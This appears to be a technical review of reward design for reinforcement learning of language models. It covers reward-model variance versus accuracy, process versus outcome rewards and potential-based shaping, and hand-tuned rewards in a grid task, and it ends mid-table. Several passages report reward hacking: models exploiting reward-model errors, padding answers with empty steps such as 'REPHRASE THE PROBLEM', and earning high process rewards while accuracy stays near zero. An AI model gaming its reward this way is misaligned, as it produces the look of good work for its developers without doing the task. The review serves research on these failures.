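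Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

### Accuracy and variance

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are for answers that the language model is likely to write. For a given prompt, it is the average squared difference between an answer's score and the model's average score. (This is not the variance of the updates, which baselines reduce.)

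Suppose a language model gives one of three answers with probabilities of 1, 49 and 50 per cent. A "lone-winner" reward scores them 1, 0.001 and 0, and a "close-second" reward scores them 1, 0.9 and 0. Both rewards rank the answers in the same order, so they have the same accuracy, but the variance is about 0.010 for the lone-winner and 0.20 for the close-second.

In the simplest kind of policy, which Razin and colleagues call tabular, each answer has its own adjustable parameter, and raising it makes that answer more likely. With exact gradients, the parameter changes at a rate of

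probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

| Answer | Probability | Lone-winner reward | Rate of change | Close-second reward | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.010 | 1 | +0.005 |
| Second | 49% | 0.001 | −0.005 | 0.9 | +0.220 |
| Worst | 50% | 0 | −0.005 | 0 | −0.226 |

The parameters change much faster under the close-second reward, but mostly in favour of the second-best answer. A high variance makes the average reward rise quickly at first, but the best answer may not be responsible for the rise.

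### Why low variance slows training

The rates in the table make up the gradient, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. Its squared length is the sum of p²(r − V)² over all answers, where p is the answer's probability, r its reward and V the average reward. The variance of the reward is the sum of p(r − V)². Since p is at most 1, p² is at most p, so the gradient can't be longer than the square root of the variance. If the variance is close to zero, the average reward is almost flat around the current policy.

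A flat starting point doesn't by itself prove that training will be slow, because the slope might steepen after a few steps. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small. Their first theorem states that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

a constant × (average reward variance under the starting model)^(−1/3)

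Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to any reward used for scoring, including the true reward that the reward model is meant to approximate. It covers models that generate text one token at a time, but assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The bound weakens if the network's outputs become much more sensitive to its parameters during training, because the constant depends on that sensitivity.

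The second theorem covers tabular policies, again with exact gradients. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the true reward rise as slowly as one likes, and a very inaccurate one that makes it rise fast. With 1,000 possible answers, the inaccurate model can rank as few as 0.2 per cent of pairs correctly. It gives one good answer a score of 1 and the others scores near zero that mostly rank them in the wrong order. With this model, the time the true reward takes to rise is at most proportional to 1 divided by the good answer's starting probability.

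The perfectly accurate model in the proof ranks all answers correctly, but its scores lie within a tiny interval. In the idealised setting, a larger step size would compensate. Razin and colleagues point out that the accurate model could instead give a high score to an answer that the starting model almost never writes. The variance would then start low and rise during training, so a step size large enough at first might later be far too large.

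With real, sampled gradients, multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise, and in preliminary tests it didn't change the overall results. (GRPO rescales scores within each group of answers, but *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster learning without that step in one run.)

### When high variance leads to the wrong answer

The three-answer example shows that the starting variance can be a poor predictor of the rest of training. Here the close-second scores are the true reward, so the starting average is 0.45. The table compares the minimum training time from the tabular version of the bound with the approximate time training takes under exact gradients. Time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size.

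| Target for the true reward | Lone-winner: minimum | Lone-winner: actual | Close-second: minimum | Close-second: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.6 | 75 | 0.8 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 82 | 1.0 | 35,000 |

Under the close-second reward, which has the higher variance, the model reaches 0.85 about six times sooner than under the lone-winner reward. It gets there by moving nearly all the probability to the second answer. The best answer's probability falls from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, and the variance falls from 0.20 to less than 0.0001. The gradient almost vanishes, so the model takes hundreds of times longer to reach 0.95 than under the lone-winner reward. Training directly on the true reward is therefore a much slower way to reach the best answer.

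Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), from the same Princeton group as the earlier paper, prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this can happen in general. They compare a true reward that gives a mediocre answer a middling score with an altered reward that gives it the lowest score. If the best answer is rare enough at the start, the middling score can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time. The altered reward leads to faster learning even though it starts with lower variance, which is the reverse of what the earlier theorem might suggest. The theorem still holds, because it gives only a minimum time.

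If π is the best answer's starting probability, the learning time is at least of order π^(−14/13) with the middling score and at most of order 1/π without it. Making the best answer a thousand times rarer therefore raises the guaranteed ratio of these times by only about 70 per cent. The three-answer example doesn't meet all of the theorem's conditions on the starting probabilities, but it shows that the actual ratio can be much larger.

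The proof also treats the answers as unrelated. In a neural network, making one answer more likely affects similar answers too. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre answer may do no harm if it resembles the best one, and may even need a middling score if the two are extremely similar. If making the two answers more likely moves the parameters in opposite directions, the delay gets longer and the model may never reach the best answer.

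In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, was trained to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. A partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and an all-or-nothing reward gave 1 only if the response followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the starting model, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the model followed both instructions about equally often at the start, either reward tended to work. There were exceptions where partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so knowing that one instruction is easier at the start isn't enough to tell which reward is better.

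### Testing the effect of variance

To test their theory, Razin and colleagues trained language models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters, using reward models of up to 8 billion. Human ratings are expensive, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a data set with several answers to each prompt. In the main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B after fine-tuning it on example answers from another data set, AlpacaFarm.

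The researchers varied the answers used to train the reward models so that the models would have different variances. For some prompts, the answer pairs came from the starting language model, and for the rest they came from UltraFeedback. The researchers used ArmoRM to label the better answer in each pair. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts.

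| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the starting model's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the starting model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

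Before training, they rescaled each reward so that its scores over all prompts together had a standard deviation of 1. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For the true reward, this share is about a quarter. Most of the rest comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others, which doesn't help a model choose between answers.

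The shrunken true reward improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For roughly the first full pass through the prompts, training on a fitted reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But with the fitted models, the true reward levelled off sooner, and it could start to fall as the language model learned to exploit their errors, a problem known as reward hacking. Training on the accurate rewards also changed the starting model less for a given improvement.

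After half a pass through the prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. The latter rose to 0.94 when variance and accuracy were averaged into one measure. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, partly because the comparison included the shrunken reward, which was perfectly accurate by design.

The evidence is weaker in the paper's other experiments. With Pythia-1B, the correlation between variance and the gain in the true reward was 0.41. It was 0.26 when that model was first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, and 0.39 with a different true reward. The fitted reward models had similar variances in the UltraFeedback experiment, so there was less of a difference to detect. The combined measure had correlations of 0.89 and 0.73 in the other two experiments, but only 0.29 in this one. Each correlation was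 calculated from only six reward models.

Razin and colleagues also rescaled the rewards so that all had the same average variance within a prompt. Their first theorem then gives the same minimum time for all of them, other things being equal. Yet the original variance correlated with the gain in the training reward (0.94) and the gain in the true reward (0.28). The average variance can't explain these remaining differences, but how the variance is distributed over prompts may. For example, shrinking the scores on half the prompts leaves the model with almost nothing to learn from on those prompts, however large the average is.

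### The best reward model depends on the language model

A reward model can give clearly different scores to the answers that one language model tends to write, but nearly equal scores to those of another. Razin and colleagues' third theorem uses two reward models, each of which gives 1 to a different good answer and −1 to everything else. A language model that already gives the first answer fairly often, but almost never gives the second, learns quickly from the first reward model and can take arbitrarily long to learn from the second. The second reward model is better for a language model that gives the second answer fairly often and the first almost never.

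To test this, they trained six language models with four public reward models. The table shows the average gain in the true reward. The percentages in the headings are scores on RewardBench, a test of reward models' accuracy.

| Language model | GRM-Llama-3B (90.9%) | GRM-Gemma-2B (88.4%) | Tulu-8B (74.5%) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
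| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The Tulu reward model worked best for the fine-tuned Llama-1B and worst for the Instruct version of the same size. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gain in the reward used for training, but it was too inaccurate for that gain to carry over to the true reward.

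With the three larger language models, however, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score always came first, although its lead on the Instruct model was within the noise. The ranking of reward models also depends on the learning algorithm. These runs used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. When Razin and colleagues switched to GRPO, Tulu's lead on the fine-tuned Llama-1B disappeared.

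*RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer version of the accuracy test, independently supports taking the language model into account. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results after PPO training. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The comparison doesn't show whether low variance caused the drop.

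Accuracy matters more if developers use the reward model only to choose between finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### How the penalty changes the optimum

So far, the lone-winner and close-second rewards have had the same optimal policy, which is to give the best answer every time. In RLHF, this is usually no longer true, because developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The language model then maximises

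average reward − λ × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π(y) is the current probability of answer y, π₀(y) is its starting probability, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

As in Cao and colleagues' analysis, r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer at the optimum. Otherwise, moving a little probability to an answer with a higher value would improve the total. Solving for π(y) gives

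π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

The gaps between scores now determine both where training ends and how fast it gets there. With λ = 0.05, the value in Razin and colleagues' experiments, the optimal policy under the lone-winner reward gives the best answer almost every time. Under the close-second reward, it gives the best answer only 13 per cent of the time and the second answer 87 per cent. The best answer scores 0.1 more than the second, which multiplies its odds against the second by e², or about 7.4, but it started out 49 times less likely. The best answer's share rises to 75 per cent with λ = 0.02 and to 99.8 per cent with λ = 0.01.

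For a fixed λ, two reward functions have the same optimum only if their scores for each prompt differ by a constant. Multiplying all scores by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing λ by ten. A designer can therefore offset a change of scale by adjusting λ, but only if the scale changes by the same factor on every prompt.

This makes the experiment with the shrunken true reward harder to interpret. On an ordinary prompt, a score difference of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers at the optimum by e²⁰, about 485 million. On the other half of the prompts, where the reward is multiplied by 0.001, the same difference changes the odds by only 2 per cent, ignoring the later rescaling. The optimal policy on those prompts is therefore almost identical to the starting model, which partly explains why the language model improves less on them, however long it trains.

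In the theorems, the time is infinite if the true reward never reaches the target, so with a penalty, "arbitrarily slow" can include never getting there. The second theorem guarantees fast learning only if λ is small enough. Razin and colleagues report that changing λ had no noticeable effect on the trends in their experiments, although too large a value made progress extremely slow.

### Attempts to use the variance

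If low variance slows training, developers could try to raise it. In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) raise it by changing the scores within each group of answers. Their algorithm maximises the variance of the new scores, weighted by the starting model's probabilities. The new scores keep the same average, stay within fixed limits and never reverse the order of two answers.

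The resulting scores take at most three values: the maximum, the minimum and one in between. For example, if four equally likely answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their new scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The variance rises from 0.085 to 0.25, but the best answer is now tied with the second, so the language model gets no extra reward for choosing the best one. The method therefore preserves the ranking only in the weak sense that it never scores a worse answer above a better one.

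Yang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with GRPO and two of the public reward models from the earlier experiments, using ArmoRM as the true reward. Over four runs per setting, adjusting the scores led to a significantly higher true reward after the same number of steps. GRPO already divides by the spread of the scores, so larger scores alone can't explain the improvement. In the example, the adjustment increases the influence of the two middle answers relative to the top and bottom ones. The experiment shows that changing the gaps between scores can help, but not that variance is the cause.

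Another option is to keep the scores and choose prompts on which they vary more. *MMR1* (2025), a project on training models to reason about images and text, does this based on a theorem that, for the basic REINFORCE method, the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. The theorem guarantees progress when the variance is high, which complements Razin and colleagues' result that progress is limited when it is low.

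Errors in automatic checking are a cleaner example of rewards that differ in learning speed but not in outcome. Suppose a checker accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The average score is then 0.1 plus 0.8 times the probability of a correct answer. If a worse checker accepts 60 per cent of correct answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones, the average is 0.5 plus 0.1 times that probability. Without a penalty, both rank all policies in the same order as a perfect checker, but the gap between correct and wrong answers is one-eighth as large with the worse checker as with the first. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts from a simplified model of training that such errors change the rate of convergence but not the final result, and its experiments support this.

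Reward models that are about equally good at choosing between answers can still give different results in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but PPO training with two of them soon led to worse answers because of reward hacking.

No one has found a reliable way to predict which reward model will work best. Shang and colleagues tried a modified accuracy score that ignores a ranking mistake if the worse answer scores below the average for the language model's answers, since training then generally won't make that answer more likely. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, this score usually predicted the gain in the true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

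## One reward at the end or credit for every step of reasoning

A language model may write dozens of steps before it answers a mathematics problem. Developers can train it with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, or a process reward, which scores each step. If a process reward is a form of potential-based shaping, it ranks all policies exactly as the outcome reward does. Many process rewards that developers use aren't potential-based shaping, and language models have learned to collect some of them without solving the problem.

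### Progress as a potential

Treat the problem and the steps so far as the state, and the next step as the action. A step has only one possible result, because it just adds text. Now pick a fixed policy as a helper, such as another language model, and let V(s) be the probability that it reaches a correct answer if it takes over in state s. The outcome reward comes only at the end, so if a step leads from s to s′, the helper's Q-value for that step is V(s′). The step's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state, is therefore

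V(s′) − V(s)

This is the change in a potential, without discounting. At the last step, the outcome takes the place of V(s′), with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (Giving the final state a potential of zero and paying the outcome separately comes to the same thing.)

Suppose the helper solves a problem 30 per cent of the time from the start, and 50, 20 and 60 per cent of the time after the model's first, second and third steps. Those steps earn 0.2, −0.3 and 0.4. A correct answer then earns another 0.4, for a total of 0.7, and a wrong one earns −0.6, for a total of −0.3. In both cases the total is the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) minus 0.3, the helper's success rate from the start.

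That chance is the same for every solution to the problem. If a developer adds α times the advantages to the outcome reward, the total is (1 + α) times the outcome reward, minus a constant for the prompt, so the ranking of policies stays the same however bad the helper is. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantages of any policy have this property, even when actions have random results.

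Rewarding each step with V(s′) itself can change which behaviour is optimal. A model that reaches a point where the helper succeeds 90 per cent of the time could add ten empty steps and collect a total reward of 9, far more than it would get for a quick correct answer. Jia and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a reward can fall short of the optimal outcome by at least a third of the maximum.

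*ViStep-RL* (2026) compared the two schemes on a small model that carries out long visual tasks. Rewarding the change in potential gave a strict success rate of 25.8 per cent, against 22.6 per cent for rewarding the current potential at every step. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 1.0 to 5.6 points. With no progress reward the rate was 23.8 per cent, so rewarding the current potential was, if anything, worse than giving no progress reward.

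### Choosing the helper

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained language models using a helper's advantages as step rewards. Earlier attempts with automatically generated step rewards had improved accuracy by only 1 or 2 per cent over outcome rewards. Setlur and colleagues think this was because those rewards measured the wrong thing or used the wrong helper to measure it.

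A helper that almost never succeeds, or almost always does, gives every step an advantage close to zero. If the model restates the question, for example, a strong helper is as likely to solve the problem after that step as before it. A useful helper has to succeed noticeably more often after some of the model's steps than after others.

Such a helper can be made by letting the model try K times and keeping the best attempt. If the model's chance of success is q, the helper's is 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose K = 4. If one step leaves the model with a 5 per cent chance and another leaves it with 10 per cent, the helper's chances are about 19 and 34 per cent, so the gap between the steps roughly triples. If the model's chances are 80 and 90 per cent, the helper's are both above 99.8 per cent, and the gap almost vanishes.

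Setlur and colleagues also present a theorem that the gain from one small update grows with the variance of the helper's advantages, but the printed proof reverses a sign. A direct calculation shows that the gain depends on the variance of the model's own advantages plus their covariance with the helper's. If the model is equally unlikely to finish from either of two steps, a helper that strongly favours one of them brings no immediate gain there, although it can lead the model to text from which it later learns to finish.

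Their experiments better support choosing a helper of moderate strength. In a toy task, a small network got a reward only for producing a complete hidden sequence of five symbols. With a suitable helper, it reached 100 per cent accuracy in 350 updates, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. Helpers outside a fairly narrow range of strength made no difference.

They then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Adding the helper's advantages raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone, and the models reached a given accuracy in about a sixth as many iterations. The 2-billion-parameter helper worked best for both models, even though they overtook it within a few updates.

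The smaller model also found correct answers more often when it had many attempts at a problem. With 64 or more attempts, the version trained only on outcomes did worse than the model had before reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration: the outcome reward discourages every step of a failed solution equally, while the helper's advantages still encourage the steps that made progress.

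The sixfold saving includes only iterations of reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues first trained another model to predict the helper's chances of success, so that they wouldn't have to run the helper during reinforcement learning. They collected more than 300,000 partial solutions and estimated each one's value from 20 completions, or about 6 million completions in all. By comparison, a full reinforcement-learning run for the smaller model uses 320,000 answers (10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32).

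### Only the immediate step counts

The shaping argument applies only if each step's update includes the rewards of all later steps. From state s onwards, the helper's advantages add up to the outcome minus V(s). The average of this sum over the model's possible continuations is the model's own chance of success after the step, minus V(s). Since V(s) doesn't depend on which step the model chooses, it acts as a baseline. The average update is therefore 1 + α times the average update from the outcome reward alone. The helper could make the updates less noisy, but it couldn't change their average direction.

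Setlur and colleagues' update doesn't include the later advantages. It weights each step by

the model's own chance of success after the step + α × the helper's advantage for that step

Their objective uses fixed states from the previous version of the model, so it ignores how a step affects later advantages. The baseline they describe for the language-model runs has the same form. Each step reward is a difference of potentials, but they don't use it as shaping, so the helper can change what the model learns.

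This can favour the worse of two steps. Suppose the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time after step A and 60 per cent after step B, while the helper succeeds 30 per cent of the time after A and 50 per cent after B. With α = 5, the value used for the smaller Gemma model, B's weight is 0.8 higher than A's. If the weights also included the advantages of later steps, A's would be 1.2 higher than B's.

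This does no lasting harm in an idealised case with exact probabilities, answers that are either right or wrong, and a model that can choose its next step freely after any text. If no continuation of a text is correct, neither the model nor the helper can succeed from there. A model that has learned to finish correctly whenever it can will therefore always give more weight to a step that keeps a correct answer possible than to one that doesn't. Applying this argument backwards from the last step shows that the update ends up favouring only optimal policies. But real training stops with an imperfect model, and before then the helper's preferences can outweigh the model's own chances of success.

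Because the update uses only the immediate step, replacing the helper's advantages with its Q-values should in theory change only the baseline. In practice, the model trained with Q-values learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and got stuck there. This step adds nothing to the solution, but it earns a positive reward whenever the helper can solve the problem. Setlur and colleagues attribute the failure to noisier updates. Adding a constant to every reward can cause similar noise in policy-gradient methods.

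### When the total is enough

Jia and colleagues ask how much a learner loses if its data contain only the total reward of each run. The data are fixed in advance, and the learner can't collect more. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the fitted rewards add up to the observed totals, then passes these to an ordinary learning algorithm. For runs of H steps, estimating a policy's value to within ε takes on the order of

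H³ × C × log(number of candidate reward functions) / ε²

runs, where C is the largest factor by which the policy visits any state and action more often than the data do. Learning from individual rewards also depends on C, so having only totals costs at most a polynomial factor in H.

Coverage of single actions is a much weaker requirement than coverage of whole runs. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, the state records only the step number, and the data come from random choices. Any particular run has about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, but each action at each step occurs in half the runs, so C is only 2.

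The fitted rewards may still contain errors that cancel, such as overrating the first half of a run by 0.3 and underrating the second half by the same amount. But if many runs pass through the same midpoint, the data combine many first halves with many second halves. The totals are right for all of them only if the error is about the same in every first half, and then it also cancels in combinations that the data don't contain.

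Text doesn't offer this advantage, because each state includes everything written so far, so answers that begin differently never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for a model that writes token by token, covering states and actions essentially means covering whole answers. Good coverage then requires data that include the kinds of answers the trained model will give.

The theorem also compares a total reward with the step rewards that add up to it. If only the final answer earns a reward, all the earlier step rewards are zero, and seeing them separately adds no information. A helper's advantages add information about what the helper can solve, so Setlur and colleagues' gains don't contradict the theorem. Jia and colleagues give a separate guarantee for learners that maximise the sum of estimated advantages, but the update in *Rewarding Progress* doesn't maximise that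 sum.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies a setting where step labels do add information. Each label records whether a step is correct, and the learner has to produce a checker for solutions instead of a policy. In the paper's example of a legal assistant, step labels provide 12 judgements per case instead of one.

### When the total hides the answer

A learner that collects its own data can get stuck in a way that a fixed, varied data set would prevent. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner has two candidate reward functions for a two-step task in which only the second choice matters.

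| Candidate | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Action 2 gives a total of 0.39 under both candidates. If the learner settles on the false candidate, it keeps taking action 2 and never gets evidence against that candidate. Trying action 1 once would expose the error, because it would give 0.40 instead of the predicted 0.38. A learner that fits the step rewards first and then chooses a policy, as Jia and colleagues do with fixed data, can therefore keep taking the worse action forever here, though it loses only 0.01 per run.

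Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting rewards and values together and favouring optimistic combinations. Their bound depends on coverability, the smallest C that any data set could achieve for all the policies under consideration. If coverability is low, learning from totals takes at most about H times as many runs as the comparable bound gives for learning from step rewards.

If it is high, the difference can be exponential. In another two-step task, a hidden direction v in d-dimensional space determines the rewards. The agent picks a direction a from a long list that includes v. Let x measure how closely a matches v, with 1 for a perfect match. The average rewards are

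first step: (1 + x + bonus) / 3

second step: (1 − x) / 3

where the bonus is positive only if a is exactly v. The second reward shows how close each guess was, so an agent that sees both rewards can work out v from a number of runs on the order of d². In the total, x cancels. Every wrong direction gives an average of 2/3, and the agent has to try them more or less one by one. With 100 dimensions, the list in the proof can contain about 640 million directions.

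The two versions of this task differ only by shaping. If one reward gives the total at the end, adding shaping with a potential equal to the first step's reward turns it into the step rewards. Here the potential gives the agent information it couldn't otherwise get, and the agent has enough information about the form of the rewards to use it.

This is consistent with the result for fixed data. Each direction leads to its own state, so a data set that covered them all would also need hundreds of millions of runs, and C would be just as large. Jia and colleagues measure difficulty by coverage, which is equally bad for both kinds of feedback in this task. The learner with step rewards succeeds because it uses the simple structure of the rewards, which is lost when they are added together. The proof is about the worst case, and neither paper shows that the answers to mathematics problems are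 hidden in this way.

### Step rewards that models exploited

Many developers train a process reward model to score each step by whether it looks correct, then add up the scores. Unlike changes in a potential, these scores don't cancel when the model being trained writes more steps. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a few high-scoring steps can offset a wrong one, and that a model can keep producing "thinking" steps without solving the problem.

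*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) had this problem when it gave a reward of 1 for each sentence that agreed with the source text and −1 for each that didn't. The model learned to write true sentences that added nothing. A progress reward would give zero to a sentence that leaves the helper's chance of success unchanged, but the paper added a penalty for sentences without new information.

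In *Stop Summation* (2025), training on the sum of the scores for each reasoning step collapsed by training step 25. Using the lowest score in each answer instead kept training stable for more than 200 training steps. The minimum isn't reward shaping either, but adding reasoning steps to an answer can't raise it. The resulting model averaged 49.3 on mathematics tests, compared with 48.3 for a model trained on checked final answers. Reward hacking still appeared at training step 270. Adding checked answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems reduced the hacking and raised the average to 53.3.

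Rewarding changes in a learned score wouldn't be enough to prevent exploitation. Over a whole answer, the changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the model is in effect training on the last score. For true shaping, the checked outcome has to replace that last score. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Under Attack* how far a learned score can diverge from the checked outcome. They trained a small model on competition problems using only process reward models, one that scored an answer by its last step and one that scored it by its worst. The rewards rose above 0.9, while accuracy stayed below 4 per cent.

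*PRPO* (2026) also reports early collapse when process rewards are the only signal. It argues that even perfectly estimated process rewards are unsafe to use alone if training compares each step's reward with the average. To fix this, it shifts the step advantages up or down according to the outcome of the whole answer.

### Departures from shaping on purpose

True shaping has no effect on a method that uses only the total reward of each answer, as GRPO usually does. The shaping terms add up to the same constant for every answer to a prompt, and GRPO subtracts that constant. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) derives a whole-answer form of shaping for GRPO and proves that it doesn't change the optimal policy, but a whole-answer bonus can affect training only through the part that differs between answers to the same prompt.

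*Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, deliberately keeps such a part. It rewards changes in a progress score but doesn't reset the score to zero at the end, so a failed attempt still receives λ times its final progress. GRPO can then learn from a group in which every attempt failed. A successful attempt gets 1 + λ, more than any failed one, but a policy that succeeds less often can still have a higher average reward. With λ = 0.5, a policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.15, while one that always gets 90 per cent of the way but never succeeds averages 0.45.

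To discourage unnecessary text, *SHAPE* (2026) starts from the shaping formula and lowers the discount factor for longer stretches of reasoning. With a factor of 0.95, a stretch that leaves the chance of success at 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.04, while one that leaves it at 0.1 incurs only 0.005. The model can therefore explore with little penalty while its chance of success is low, but is penalised more for continuing once it is close to an answer.

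*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards intermediate results that also appear in a reference solution. It proves that this reward has the same optimal policies as the outcome reward, provided some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. The proof doesn't cover how suboptimal policies rank, so a partly trained model may still earn more reward by collecting intermediate results than by finishing more often.

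Whether step rewards help also depends on the kind of reasoning. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training only on outcomes made models worse at abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of given facts, than they were before reinforcement learning. Giving a weight of 0.2 to matching the expected reasoning steps was enough to reverse the decline. But *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many ways of dividing answers into steps and scoring them, with three model sizes and two data sets, and found none that helped. Step rewards that seemed plausible were specific to one type of problem, and what worked as a measure of progress in linear algebra was very different from the measure needed for logical inference.

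## Rewards tuned by hand to one learning algorithm

Most designers try a reward function, watch an agent learn from it, and adjust it until the results improve. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 22 had refined their latest reward function this way. The resulting reward suits the learning algorithm and settings the designer used, but Booth and colleagues found that it may work badly with others.

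### A task with a separate score

The test task, Hungry Thirsty, comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). The agent moves around a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step except the one after it eats, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. Drinking ends its thirst, which returns with a probability of 10 per cent on each step. An attempt lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

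A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task score corresponds to (0, 0, 1, 1). Booth and colleagues trained agents on many other choices of the four numbers but always evaluated the agents by the task score, added up over all of training, so an agent can get a high total only by learning early.

Researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, with ten agents for each, and ranked the reward functions by the results. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.04 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.5, 0.07 between 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05.

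Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared Q-learning, PPO, A2C (another policy-gradient method) and DDQN (a variant of DQN) on 107 reward functions. The rankings from PPO and A2C were the most similar, with a tau of 0.25, meaning that about 62 per cent of pairs of reward functions were in the same order in both. For the other pairs of algorithms, tau was between −0.08 and 0.13.

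Some of this disagreement must be noise, because ten runs each are too few to reliably rank reward functions that work about equally well. But the largest differences persisted over 1,000 further runs. The reward function (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5), which came first at a discount factor of 0.99, also did at least as well at the other two discount factors, 0.8 and 0.5, as the reward functions that had come first there. At the higher learning rate, it fell well behind the best.

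### How many of the rewards were equivalent

Booth and colleagues excluded only reward functions that obviously favour staying at the water, so many of the 5,196 may have the wrong optimal policy. The 107 have the right optimal policy when food and water are in adjacent corners, but not necessarily in other layouts. An agent can therefore score low because it learned slowly or because it learned the wrong behaviour. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal.

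However, some of the reward functions are strictly equivalent, ranking all policies exactly as the task score does. An agent can be thirsty but not hungry only if its thirst returns on the same step as it eats. This is a matter of chance, so the last two numbers affect the ranking only through their average, weighted 10 and 90 per cent. A reward function is equivalent to the task score if its first two numbers are equal and lower than this average, and about 360 of the 5,196 reward functions meet this condition. They differ from the task score only by a constant, a positive factor and a redistribution of reward between possible next states. The constant does not affect the ranking because every attempt lasts 200 steps.

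The table shows six of them, with average scores over 1,000 runs. The second column gives the penalty for a hungry step divided by the extra reward for eating.

| Reward function | Penalty relative to gain from eating | Score with γ = 0.99 | Score with a lower γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.09 | 98,000 | 101,000 (γ = 0.5) |
| (−1, −1, 0, 1) | 0.53 | 60,000 | 99,000 (γ = 0.5) |
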